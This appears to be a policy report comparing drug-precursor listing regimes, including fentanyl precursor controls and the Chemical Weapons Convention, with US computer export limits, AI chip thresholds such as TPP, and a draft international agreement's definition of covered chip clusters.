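### Production moves to Mexico

Methamphetamine stayed available because small American laboratories had never made most of it. The DEA estimated that laboratories able to make less than ten pounds at a time supplied 35% of what Americans used in 2004. Large laboratories, mostly in Mexico, supplied much of the rest. Dobkin and colleagues cite an official estimate that the large laboratories' share fell from 80% to 65% just before the state limits and then returned to 80%. Seizures of the drug at the south-western border rose by 19% between 2004 and 2006.

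Traffickers had already moved between countries to find precursors. According to Franco, they bought precursors in Canada until the government began to regulate them in 2003, then shifted production to Mexico. Mexico restricted imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009, which seems to have contributed to the revival of small laboratories in the United States. Some American buying rings sold tablets through brokers to Mexican-run laboratories in California.

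Producers in Mexico also turned to other starting materials, so limits on cold medicine no longer affected much of the supply. Ephedrine had itself become the main starting material only after American authorities restricted an earlier one and pursued the motorcycle gangs that used it, and that switch gave users a stronger drug.

In the long run, methamphetamine became cheaper and purer. Between 2007 and 2015, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 and average purity rose from 56% to 92%, according to DEA figures in *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. American production eventually declined again, by 56% between 2010 and 2015. Precursor controls may have contributed, but cheap imports also gave people less reason to make their own.

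### Were the limits worth the trouble?

Critics argue that the limits burdened millions of innocent buyers while traffickers adapted. Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills* points out that methamphetamine later reached its highest purity and lowest price since 2005, the year of the federal act. This does not prove that the act had no effect, because the drug might have been even cheaper without it. But Dobkin and colleagues, who used a much better method, found no effect on price or use.

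Some buyers also lost a medicine that worked. In Mississippi, annual sales of pseudoephedrine fell from about 749,000 packs in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Manufacturers had replaced it in many products with phenylephrine, which cannot be made into methamphetamine, but sales of phenylephrine in Mississippi did not rise. Some of the lost sales had presumably supplied methamphetamine laboratories, but some people with colds must have gone without. In 2023 advisers to the Food and Drug Administration concluded that phenylephrine tablets do not relieve a blocked nose at the standard dose.

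The case for the limits is that laboratories catch fire, poison buildings and injure children. GAO reports that laboratories affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011. Tennessee officials removed 1,625 children from homes with laboratories between 2007 and 2011, and their foster care cost about $70 million. Most buyers, meanwhile, lost only a little time because of the limits. Even in the states that required a prescription, pharmacy boards and patient groups told GAO they had received few complaints.

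No study has compared the costs and benefits, but they can be estimated roughly. At the 2012 rate, the 17 states in the shared tracking system would have recorded about 32 million purchases a year. If the identity check and logbook took two minutes per purchase, buyers spent about a million hours a year on them, worth perhaps $25 million. Scott Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that cleaning up laboratories and treating the injured cost $61 million nationwide in 2005. A 36% reduction would save about $22 million. That is close to the value of the buyers' time, but it leaves out foster care, on which Tennessee alone spent around $14 million a year. The retail limits were therefore probably worthwhile as a measure against laboratories, at least while the reduction lasted. They did little about methamphetamine itself, which cost American society some $23 billion in 2005.

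A limit on AI chips could not rely on the same defence. A methamphetamine laboratory endangers its neighbours wherever the drug ends up, so closing it helps even if users find another supplier. The danger from a small unregistered cluster is the model that someone might train on it, so closing the cluster achieves little if they can train the same model in another country.

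## How were the lists revised when traffickers changed chemicals?

Traffickers can get around a quantity limit by splitting purchases or by switching to a chemical that is not on the list. When they switch, governments have to notice the substitute, agree that it is a problem and list it, and by then the traffickers may have switched again. Fentanyl precursors are the best recent example, because governments have added seven of them to the UN tables since 2017.

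### How a chemical gets onto the UN tables

Article 12 of the 1988 convention sets out the procedure for revising the lists (United Nations, 1988). Any member government or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) can start it by sending evidence to the UN Secretary-General. The INCB is an independent body of experts that monitors how governments apply the drug treaties. The Secretary-General passes the proposal to all members for comment.

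INCB then assesses the chemical. To support a listing, it must find that traffickers frequently use the chemical to make an illicit drug, and that the drug does enough harm to warrant international action. It also considers how important the chemical is to lawful industry, and how easily lawful users and traffickers could replace it. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body made up of governments, must accept INCB's scientific findings but can weigh other factors. Two-thirds of the Commission's members must vote for a listing. The decision binds every member country 180 days after the Secretary-General announces it, unless a government appeals and the UN's Economic and Social Council reverses it. Removing a chemical follows the same steps.

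The test of frequent use protects industry from controls on chemicals that nobody misuses, but it also stops INCB from recommending a listing just because traffickers are likely to try a chemical next. INCB needs evidence from governments, and many are slow to provide it. According to INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025), only 81 of the convention's 191 member states sent their annual figures by the June 2024 deadline. By November, 115 governments had done so, but only 33 had explained how traffickers obtained or used the chemicals. Even so, the tables have grown from 12 entries to 51 chemicals.

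The whole procedure takes about a year. The United States proposed three fentanyl precursors (4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl) in October 2021, as INCB reported at the time. The Commission voted to list them in March 2022, according to INCB's *Precursors and chemicals frequently used in the illicit manufacture of narcotic drugs* (2023), and the listing took effect that November. The Commission voted to list the next two fentanyl precursors on 19 March 2024, and the listing took effect 259 days later, on 3 December. The 180-day waiting period began only when the Secretary-General notified governments, about eleven weeks after the vote.

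### Seven fentanyl precursors

China is the main source of the precursors that Mexican groups use to make fentanyl, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. A UN listing therefore has little effect until China applies it. The United States usually acted before the UN or China did.

| Precursors | US control | UN control | Chinese control |
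|---|---|---|---|
| NPP and ANPP | 2007 (NPP), 2010 (ANPP) | October 2017 | 2018 |
| 4-AP, 1-boc-4-AP and norfentanyl | 2020 (4-AP and norfentanyl) | November 2022 | September 2024 |
| 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone | 2023 (4-piperidone) | December 2024 | June 2025 |

Nobody knows when traffickers first tried each chemical, so any estimate of the delay is a minimum. The DEA usually acts on evidence of misuse, which suggests that traffickers were using 4-AP by 2020. If so, they had it for at least two years before the UN listing took effect and about four before China's did. There is direct evidence for 1-boc-4-piperidone. American authorities seized 2.5 tonnes of it on the way to Mexico in 2023, at least eleven months before the UN controlled it and about a year and a half before China did.

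The UN has become faster at listing precursors. It listed NPP a decade after the United States did, but 4-piperidone only about a year and a half after. But China took 22 months to apply the UN listing of 4-AP, even though the listing already bound China. Exovera's *China Imposes Controls on Three Fentanyl Precursors* (2024) notes that China announced the controls two days after senior Chinese and American officials met.

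Listing a chemical did not always stop the trade in it. In December 2024, three months after the Chinese controls took effect, Exovera found at least seven Chinese companies still advertising 4-AP or 1-boc-4-AP. One promised "safe delivery" to Mexico, the United States and Canada. Sales by these companies may have been legal, because China required records and export licences but had not banned the chemicals. Authorities also seized more than 580 kilograms of ANPP in 2023, six years after its UN listing. Lawful international trade in ANPP is only about two grams a year, so INCB suspects that traffickers buy it outside the regulated market.

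Customs codes are updated even more slowly. NPP and ANPP did not get their own international codes until January 2022, more than four years after they were listed. The chemicals listed in 2024 must wait for the next edition of the codes in 2028, although governments can adopt temporary codes. Without its own code, a chemical is shipped under a broad heading that also covers many harmless ones.

Still, listing a chemical in Table I lets importing countries ask for notice of shipments. In March 2025, three months after the UN listing of 1-boc-4-piperidone took effect, authorities used INCB's online system for these notices to stop a three-tonne shipment of the chemical. Mishra (2026), writing for the UN's news service, reports that the shipment could have been used to make up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of fentanyl.

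There are also signs that the listings reduced supply. The DEA believes that some Chinese companies have become reluctant to sell controlled precursors abroad, and that many fentanyl producers in Mexico may be struggling to get some of these chemicals. American deaths from synthetic opioids fell by 52%, from 77,695 in the year to June 2023 to about 37,400 in 2025. The listings probably explain only part of this fall, because there were other changes too, including wider access to drugs that reverse an overdose.

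### Listing whole families

When a list names chemicals one at a time, their close relatives remain legal. Traffickers can order a designer precursor, which is a relative made specifically to get round the controls. In the year to November 2024, governments told INCB about more than 500 incidents involving 147 substances, of which only 18 were on the UN tables.

One remedy is to list a whole family of chemicals at once. China did this for finished drugs in 2019, when it controlled all fentanyl-related substances as a class. In 2016 and 2017, 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from incoming shipments came from China. After the change, they found almost none arriving directly from China, but Chinese traders switched to selling precursors and production moved to Mexico. China has since controlled other families of synthetic opioids, most recently the orphines from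 1 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026).

Families of precursors are harder to list because some members may have lawful uses. In March 2022 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs still encouraged governments to list them. Canada extended its listing of 4-piperidone to derivatives and analogues, which automatically covered 1-boc-4-piperidone. In December 2024 the UN listed 16 designer precursors from two families, all used to make amphetamine-type drugs. But the UN tables still name each chemical individually, so they don't cover unnamed relatives. China controls all relatives of the same type, including those nobody has made yet.

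Under an open-ended definition, sellers, customs officers and judges have to work out whether it covers an unfamiliar chemical. To help them, INCB sent governments a list of specific chemicals that its own broad definitions cover. The definitions still apply to chemicals missing from that list, but non-chemists will probably rely on the names.

### Watch lists and voluntary checks

INCB also keeps a watch list of chemicals that traffickers are known to use but that are not on the UN tables, and it can change this list without a vote or a 180-day wait. Since October 2022, governments have been able to warn each other about shipments of unlisted chemicals through a voluntary version of the online system. By late 2024, 15 countries were sending these warnings and 66 governments were receiving them regularly. China reported stopping 39 shipments of GBL in 2022, totalling almost 510,000 litres.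 GBL, which has many industrial uses, is not on the UN tables, so a national authority can evidently stop suspicious shipments of a chemical without an international listing.

But a voluntary system has gaps. About 50 countries control at least one chemical that is not on the UN tables, and their lists differ, so traffickers can look for the country with the weakest rules. INCB encourages governments to identify every industry that handles useful chemicals and to ask companies to report odd orders. In 2024 it also began developing software to search online marketplaces for suspicious offers.

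China has relied on public warnings to industry. It issued them in 2019, 2023, 2025 and twice in 2026, most recently about medetomidine and tartaric acid, according to Xinhua's *China warns against diversion of two chemicals for narcotics production* (2026). The US State Department complained in March 2025 that China had often failed to act against companies selling unlisted precursors. Chinese police have since reported seizing 27.7 tonnes of unlisted precursors, so China does back the warnings with some enforcement.

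China has revised its export controls much faster than the UN has revised its tables. In November 2025 it began requiring permits to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. It added three more in May 2026 and another two on 22 September, and the last change took effect the same day. Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the first two rounds followed meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi and the third came just before one. Limits that governments revise as part of a diplomatic bargain can change quickly, but the changes may stop if relations worsen. Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) reports that exports of the 18 chemicals to other countries don't need these permits, so traffickers could route shipments through those countries. A separate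 permit list covers Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan.

### Chemicals with no lawful use

Under the 1988 convention, prosecutors have to show that a suspect knew a chemical would be used to make drugs. INCB says this requirement can hinder investigations. If a chemical has no lawful use, a government can reverse the burden of proof by banning the chemical except for people who can show a good reason to have it. INCB marks such chemicals on its watch list and urges governments to take special measures against them.

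The European Commission proposed new rules along these lines in its *Proposal on monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025). They target designer precursors, which the Commission describes as having no known legitimate use except innovation and research. A research laboratory could therefore justify holding a small amount, but a trafficker would have trouble doing so. According to the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*, the rules would apply to possession and use as well as trade. They would also put trade within the EU and trade across its borders under one regulation. A briefing for the European Parliament (Bąkowski, 2026) describes the proposal as still in progress in June 2026.

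The EU still lists chemicals by name. Nine more came under control on 18 September 2026, after the EU's drugs agency first assessed precursors in 2025. The agency's announcement, EUDA (2026), says industry got four months to adapt.

Reversing the burden would not have solved the fentanyl problem. The UN has listed five fentanyl precursors since 2022, and a July 2025 INCB presentation marks only one, 1-boc-4-AP, as having no known legitimate use. The other four would still need ordinary controls, with records and licences for lawful buyers.

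### A ban that does not depend on the list

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, by contrast, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A chemical missing from the treaty's schedules may not be subject to routine declarations and inspections, but using it as a weapon is still illegal.

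This may be why members left the schedules unchanged for so long. They first agreed to add chemicals in November 2019, 22 years after the treaty came into force. The Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) describes the two proposals they approved, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia, which together added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1. The additions took effect in June 2020, after the same 180-day wait as under the drug convention. Few if any American companies made the chemicals commercially, and nobody responded when BIS asked industry about the likely impact.

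The additions included the Novichok nerve agents. In March 2018, attackers had used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, against a former Russian spy and his daughter. No schedule listed the agent at the time, but the general purpose criterion already made it a chemical weapon. If the treaty had banned only scheduled chemicals, the attackers could have avoided the ban by choosing an unlisted chemical.

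The criterion depends on intent, which is a weakness because inspectors can measure how much of a chemical a plant has but often can't tell what the owner plans to do with it. So listing the Novichoks was still worthwhile, because anyone who makes or ships them now has to declare it.

### How far the comparison applies to AI chips

A limit on AI hardware can avoid some of these problems by defining chips by their performance. Like a family listing, such a definition covers products that don't exist yet. It is also easier to apply, because an engineer can test a chip's speed, whereas deciding whether one chemical is an analogue of another can require judgement. Manufacturers may still design chips that fall just below the limit, as happened under earlier controls on computers.

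The small number of chip makers is another advantage. Many companies can make a new precursor, and governments often learn of it only when police seize some. A new AI chip takes years to develop, and TSMC will probably manufacture it. Regulators could require its designer to report the specifications before the first sale, then update their rules without waiting for evidence of misuse.

Delay is more harmful with chips, however, because chips sold before a rule changes keep working for years. A drug producer needs fresh precursor for every batch, so even a late listing can interrupt production. Almost three years passed between the American proposal on 4-AP and the Chinese controls. At the rate of progress between Nvidia's P100 and H100, the computing speed that a dollar buys would roughly quadruple in that time. A new rule would miss the accumulated stock unless it applied to chips that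 people already own. Durability does make enforcement easier in one way, since inspectors can count a chip long after its sale, whereas precursor is used up in production.

The closest counterpart in chemistry to a better algorithm is a switch to a stronger drug, such as from heroin to fentanyl, which makes each kilogram of product more dangerous. But governments can list a stronger drug, customs officers can seize it, and a kilogram of precursor can yield only a fixed maximum amount. Nobody has found a comparable maximum for what AI developers can get out of a chip. A better algorithm is also just information, so once someone publishes it, every suitable chip in the world becomes more useful for training, including those that owners bought lawfully under the old limit. Governments would have to lower the limit itself, because listing more chips would not help.

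Reversing the burden of proof would also be harder to justify for chips, since most of their owners have a lawful use for them. Requiring every university laboratory to prove that its use is lawful would be excessive. Asking the owners of the largest clusters to explain what the clusters are for would be more reasonable, since these owners are few and can handle the paperwork.

A general purpose criterion would be a useful backstop to a numerical limit. A law could forbid anyone to assemble hardware for prohibited training, however few chips they have, and this rule would still apply after the number went out of date. But the law could not rely on harmful intent the way the Chemical Weapons Convention does, because a company that trains a dangerous model may sincerely believe it is building a useful product. The law would have to define which kinds of training it prohibits, and those definitions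 would need updating too.

A compute limit should not copy the drug system's test of frequent use. With drugs, governments can wait for seizures and overdoses, act on that evidence and still prevent many later deaths. Supporters of compute limits fear a single catastrophe that nobody could reverse. A regulator who shared that fear would have to lower the limit based on forecasts, which would be much weaker evidence to show the owners who objected.

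## What happened to earlier limits on computer hardware?

American limits on exporting fast computers fell behind mainly because a lawful industry kept building faster machines, whereas lists of precursors fell behind because traffickers worked to evade them. Presidents raised the main computer limit seven times between 1993 and 2002, by a factor of nearly a thousand in total. Newer limits on exporting AI chips began in October 2022, and within about a month Nvidia had a chip that fell just outside them. Although these rules restricted exports rather than ownership, the officials who wrote them also had to decide how much computing power to allow.

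### From 195 to 190,000

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies controlled the export of nearly all computers to communist countries. Personal computers made this impractical, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT. Officials then concentrated on supercomputers, which came almost entirely from the United States and Japan. Under a 1984 agreement, the two governments coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest machines, which they identified by name. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments, reports that manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary because the agreement's terms were secret.

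In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed a published limit equal to the peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from 1976. In 1991 the two governments settled on a limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a score that officials calculate from a machine's specifications. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described fixed limits for supercomputers as already obsolete and favoured some form of indexing, but governments kept using fixed limits. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists the limits that followed.

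| Set or announced | Limit in MTOPS | Roughly how long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 2 years |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 3½ years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 7 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 1 year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4 years |

From 1996, the figures apply to countries such as China and Russia. Until August 2000, they cover only civilian buyers there, and military buyers faced lower limits.

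On average, the limit doubled every year for a decade. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, about as fast as the fastest computer a Chinese company could have bought without a licence in 1996.

The last limit, 190,000 MTOPS, lasted longest because officials had set it well ahead of the market. The White House had justified it by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO asked the ten companies named in the prediction and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server (*Export Controls*, 2002). The prediction had come from the industry, and the Commerce Department had done no formal study of its own. A generous limit lasts longer, but in its early years it allows exports of machines that rivals cannot yet build or buy elsewhere.

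Congress also slowed the process. A law of November 1997 required exporters to give notice before selling fast computers to certain countries, and made the president wait six months before raising the speed at which notice was required. One increase, announced in February 2000, took effect on 14 August, and the president announced the next one sixteen days later.

Officials forgot to update some of the lesser limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) acknowledges that a 500 MTOPS limit in one section of the rules had been "repeatedly overlooked" while the main limit rose. Another limit, for anti-terrorism controls, was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from the mid-1980s.

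### The floor-and-ceiling test

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed a method for choosing the export limit that would depend less on bargaining between agencies and manufacturers. They started from the premise that a limit is worthwhile only if some military tasks need a very fast computer, some hostile country is capable of carrying out those tasks, and governments can keep the computer out of that country's hands. The method uses the need for speed and the ability to control machines to work out a lower and an upper bound for the limit.

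The floor for a useful limit is the speed of the fastest machine that hostile countries already have or that governments cannot keep from a determined buyer, whichever is faster. A limit below the floor burdens exporters and stops almost nobody. The ceiling is the speed needed for the least demanding military task that a machine at the floor cannot do. A limit above the ceiling lets buyers get machines that can do that task. If the floor rises until machines at that speed can do every important military task, no limit can work.

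Goodman and colleagues estimated the floor by judging how hard each model would be to track. Small, cheap machines that dealers sell by the thousand are hard to track, and so are machines that owners can upgrade themselves. In 1994, for example, the American manufacturer Silicon Graphics sold a computer with two processors for $128,000 and a full version with 18 for $1.2 million. The owner of the smaller one could add processors without telling anyone. The researchers assumed that governments lose control of a model about two years after its first sale, when a second-hand market has formed. On that basis, they put the floor in mid-1995 at between 4,000 and 5,000 MTOPS.

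For the ceiling, they reviewed about 700 uses of fast computers in the US Defense Department and asked some of the engineers for the least computing power that would do the job. Many of these tasks already fell below the floor. For example, engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, and designing a simple nuclear weapon needed far less than 4,000. But one group of tasks, including the development of acoustic sensors, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting, needed at least about 10,000.

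The workable range was therefore about 4,200 to 7,000 MTOPS. Officials who wanted as much control as possible would choose a limit near the bottom of that range. Officials who also cared about trade could raise it above the speeds where ordinary sales were concentrated, as long as it stayed below the speeds where dangerous uses were concentrated. A limit of 7,000 left out very few military tasks that a limit of 4,000 would have covered.

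The range was also about to close. Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach about 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The computing needed for a given task also tends to fall as software improves. The controls could continue only if the armed forces kept finding new tasks that needed still faster machines. The researchers expected this to happen, and recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

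The government set the limit for civilian buyers at 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996 and kept it there until 1999. If the forecast was right, the limit worked for less than two years and then stayed in force for about two more.

### What GAO found wrong

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence for its floor. The study gave only a vague range, from 200 to several thousand, for how many machines are too many to track, and never estimated what better tracking would cost. GAO's own enquiries suggested that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without facing restrictions, because Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

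This criticism is strong, since the floor depends partly on how much governments are willing to spend. The study itself called a tolerable cost subjective. But a few leaks can be enough to defeat an export limit. In 1998, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal exports after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

The study's sponsors had asked for an analysis of what hostile countries could do with fast computers, and GAO also faulted the study for omitting it. The researchers replied that the government did not collect the necessary data. Officials then chose a limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, well below the study's floor, and could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at it. The new limits saved exporters a lot of paperwork, as the number of export licences for computers fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

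### Linking ordinary machines together

Buyers could also get around the limit by connecting many slower computers into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues knew this but gave clusters little weight when they set the floor. The links between ordinary workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer. Clusters therefore did badly on problems whose parts must constantly exchange data, such as weather prediction, though they did well on problems that divide into independent parts.

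Five years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit on a single machine was 28,000. A research centre in India had one. GAO called the controls ineffective, and the experts it consulted said that MTOPS was out of date because it did not account for clusters. Scientists at the Los Alamos National Laboratory said that a cluster is easier to build than to operate, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters were still inferior to true supercomputers. Both objections may have been right for the hardest problems, but given GAO's figures, the limit almost certainly no longer kept raw computing power from anyone with technical skill.

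In 2006, governments replaced MTOPS with a new unit, Adjusted Peak Performance. According to BIS, MTOPS overstated the speed of cheap processors because it included the short operations they used for sound and video. The new unit includes only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, the specialised kind in many supercomputers, by 0.9 and the speed of others by 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion. Ordinary clusters were allowed more partly because some Chinese ones were already among the 500 fastest computers in the world.

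Regulators continued to raise the limit after adopting the new unit, Adjusted Peak Performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* describes an increase that followed a presidential report of February 2011, and the bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised it again. The unit also became less useful for measuring AI hardware as developers came to rely on 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which it does not count.

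### AI chips that just missed the limit

On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send the fastest AI chips to China. It measured them by what it now calls Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or 15,840. At 8-bit precision it performs about twice as many operations of half the length, which gives the same result. If a chip's results differ between precisions, the highest one counts.

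A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS evidently based both thresholds on Nvidia's A100, which had a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The link condition addressed the old problem of clusters. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, so slow links leave them idle.

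But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could escape it by changing one. It slowed the A100's links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100 to make the H800, which had more than three times the TPP limit. Like designer precursors, both chips were close relatives of restricted products but legal to sell. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, so the slower links cannot have been a severe handicap.

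In October 2023, BIS dropped the rule's condition on links and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from combining many small but advanced chips, it also limited performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more, just below the A100's density of about 6.

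The new rule also created a tier just below the limit, mainly for chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800. Exporters had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping such a chip to a country such as China, and BIS could then require a licence application. This let officials see products designed to fall just below the limit. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density just low enough to stay out of the tier.

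| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed, gigabytes a second | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | free | licence |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | licence | licence |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | free | licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | free | free |

Consumer chips followed the same pattern. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, was slightly above that. Within months the company released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a TPP just under the limit.

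The H20 also exposed a weakness in TPP, which ignores how fast a chip can read from memory. The speed at which a chip runs a finished model often depends on this, and the H20 reads from memory faster than the H100. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 after all, then in July said that it would grant licences. The 2022 limit had lasted a year before BIS rewrote it, but Nvidia got round it within weeks. Because so few companies design these chips, officials knew which products to look at next.

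### Limits on quantity

Limits on individual chips do not restrict how many a buyer can collect. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed quantity by requiring companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Like other cluster limits, the requirement applied only to machines joined by fast networking in a single data centre.

Probably no AI cluster was that large when Biden signed the order. Colossus 1 reached about 100,000 H100-equivalents within a year, and by late 2026 the threshold would probably have covered dozens of sites. Wider coverage is fairly harmless in a reporting rule, because the government learns about more clusters without forbidding any. The order also told the Commerce Department to update the definition regularly. BIS proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President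 Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The threshold was in force for less than 15 months, too short a time for advances in technology to make it obsolete.

Biden's government went much further in its last week in office. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, describes how the diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, and countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries each got a national allowance of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. Individual buyers could order up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100-equivalents, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the national allowance. Companies that met security standards could apply for much more.

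This was the closest the United States has come to limiting how much AI hardware people in other countries could accumulate. The allowance was set in TPP, so faster chips used it up sooner and chip designers had no reason to aim just below a performance threshold. The exemption for small orders left an obvious loophole, since a large order could be split among several buyers. Thirty separate buyers could together import another 51,000 H100-equivalents each year. The national allowance might also have looked small very soon, since the largest single data centre in the United States held 29 times as much by late November 2026.

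The allowances were never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline for companies to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### A share instead of a number

In January 2026 the government loosened the limits on sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The thresholds again follow particular products. AMD's MI325X, one of the two chips the rule gives as examples, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit. The TPP above which Chinese buyers could expect a refusal had more than quadrupled in a little over three years.

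Officials raised the 1990s limits largely because they thought buyers could get fast computers anyway. The increase was mainly a choice about trade and strategy, and a later government could reverse it. The officials' argument is weaker for AI chips, because China still makes relatively few.

The rule also caps the quantity of each product that a company may ship to China and Macau at half the quantity it has shipped to customers in the United States. Officials do not have to revise this ratio as the industry grows, because the cap rises with American sales. But the ratio applies to each product separately, so a company with two eligible chips has two allowances, and the ratio does not limit the total computing power that China can buy.

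Eligibility is also limited to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a manufacturer cannot design a new one to fit. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. As American customers move on to newer chips, the allowances for the old ones will stop growing, and China's permitted purchases will fall further behind the best chips available. The limit will therefore get stricter over time unless BIS admits newer chips, which manufacturers will presumably ask it to do.

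Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule on sales to overseas data centres that serve other companies. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule adds restrictions on data centres in more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Data centres and chip exporters must also investigate who owns or controls their customers, to stop companies based in those countries from training advanced models on American chips through an intermediary.

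The same rule requires new licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences. These measures depend on who the customer is and where the chips go, so they will not go out of date just because chips get faster. But like the lists of precursors, they will need revising whenever the trade moves.

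## What should be counted, and who should be exempt?

Anyone who limits the ownership of AI chips has to choose a unit for measuring them, decide which chips to count together as one owner's, and decide whether to exempt people such as gamers and scientists. American export officials have measured computers in several units since 1991, and buyers or manufacturers found something that each unit missed. MIRI's draft agreement gives unusually detailed answers to these questions, although some of them already fit the newest chips badly.

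### The covered chip cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a "covered chip cluster" as a group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. An H100 performs 990 TFLOP/s (trillion operations a second) at 16-bit precision, so the limit is 16 × 990 = 15,840 TFLOP/s. Two eight-chip H100 servers in the same building are exactly at the limit, and adding a third would exceed it.

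The draft does not define "in one place". A US export rule from October 2022 was more exact. According to the accounting firm KPMG, it covered supercomputers that reached 100,000 TFLOP/s at 64-bit precision, or 200,000 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A hall 20 metres long, 15 metres wide and 4 metres high has about that volume. Inspectors can easily check a fixed volume, but an owner could avoid the rule by splitting the machine between two halls. MIRI's conditions on links and joint work would still cover that machine. The 25-gigabit figure is faster than almost any home internet connection, so ordinary people would not exceed it by accident. Governments may have to raise it as home connections improve.

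The draft allows private ownership of covered clusters. A large data centre can stay where it is, as long as the government declares the site and inspectors can monitor what the chips do. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger, monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving AI chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so an owner could not remove chips from the count just by reporting them broken.

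Newer chips reach the limit in much smaller numbers. The table uses specifications from Nvidia and from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm.

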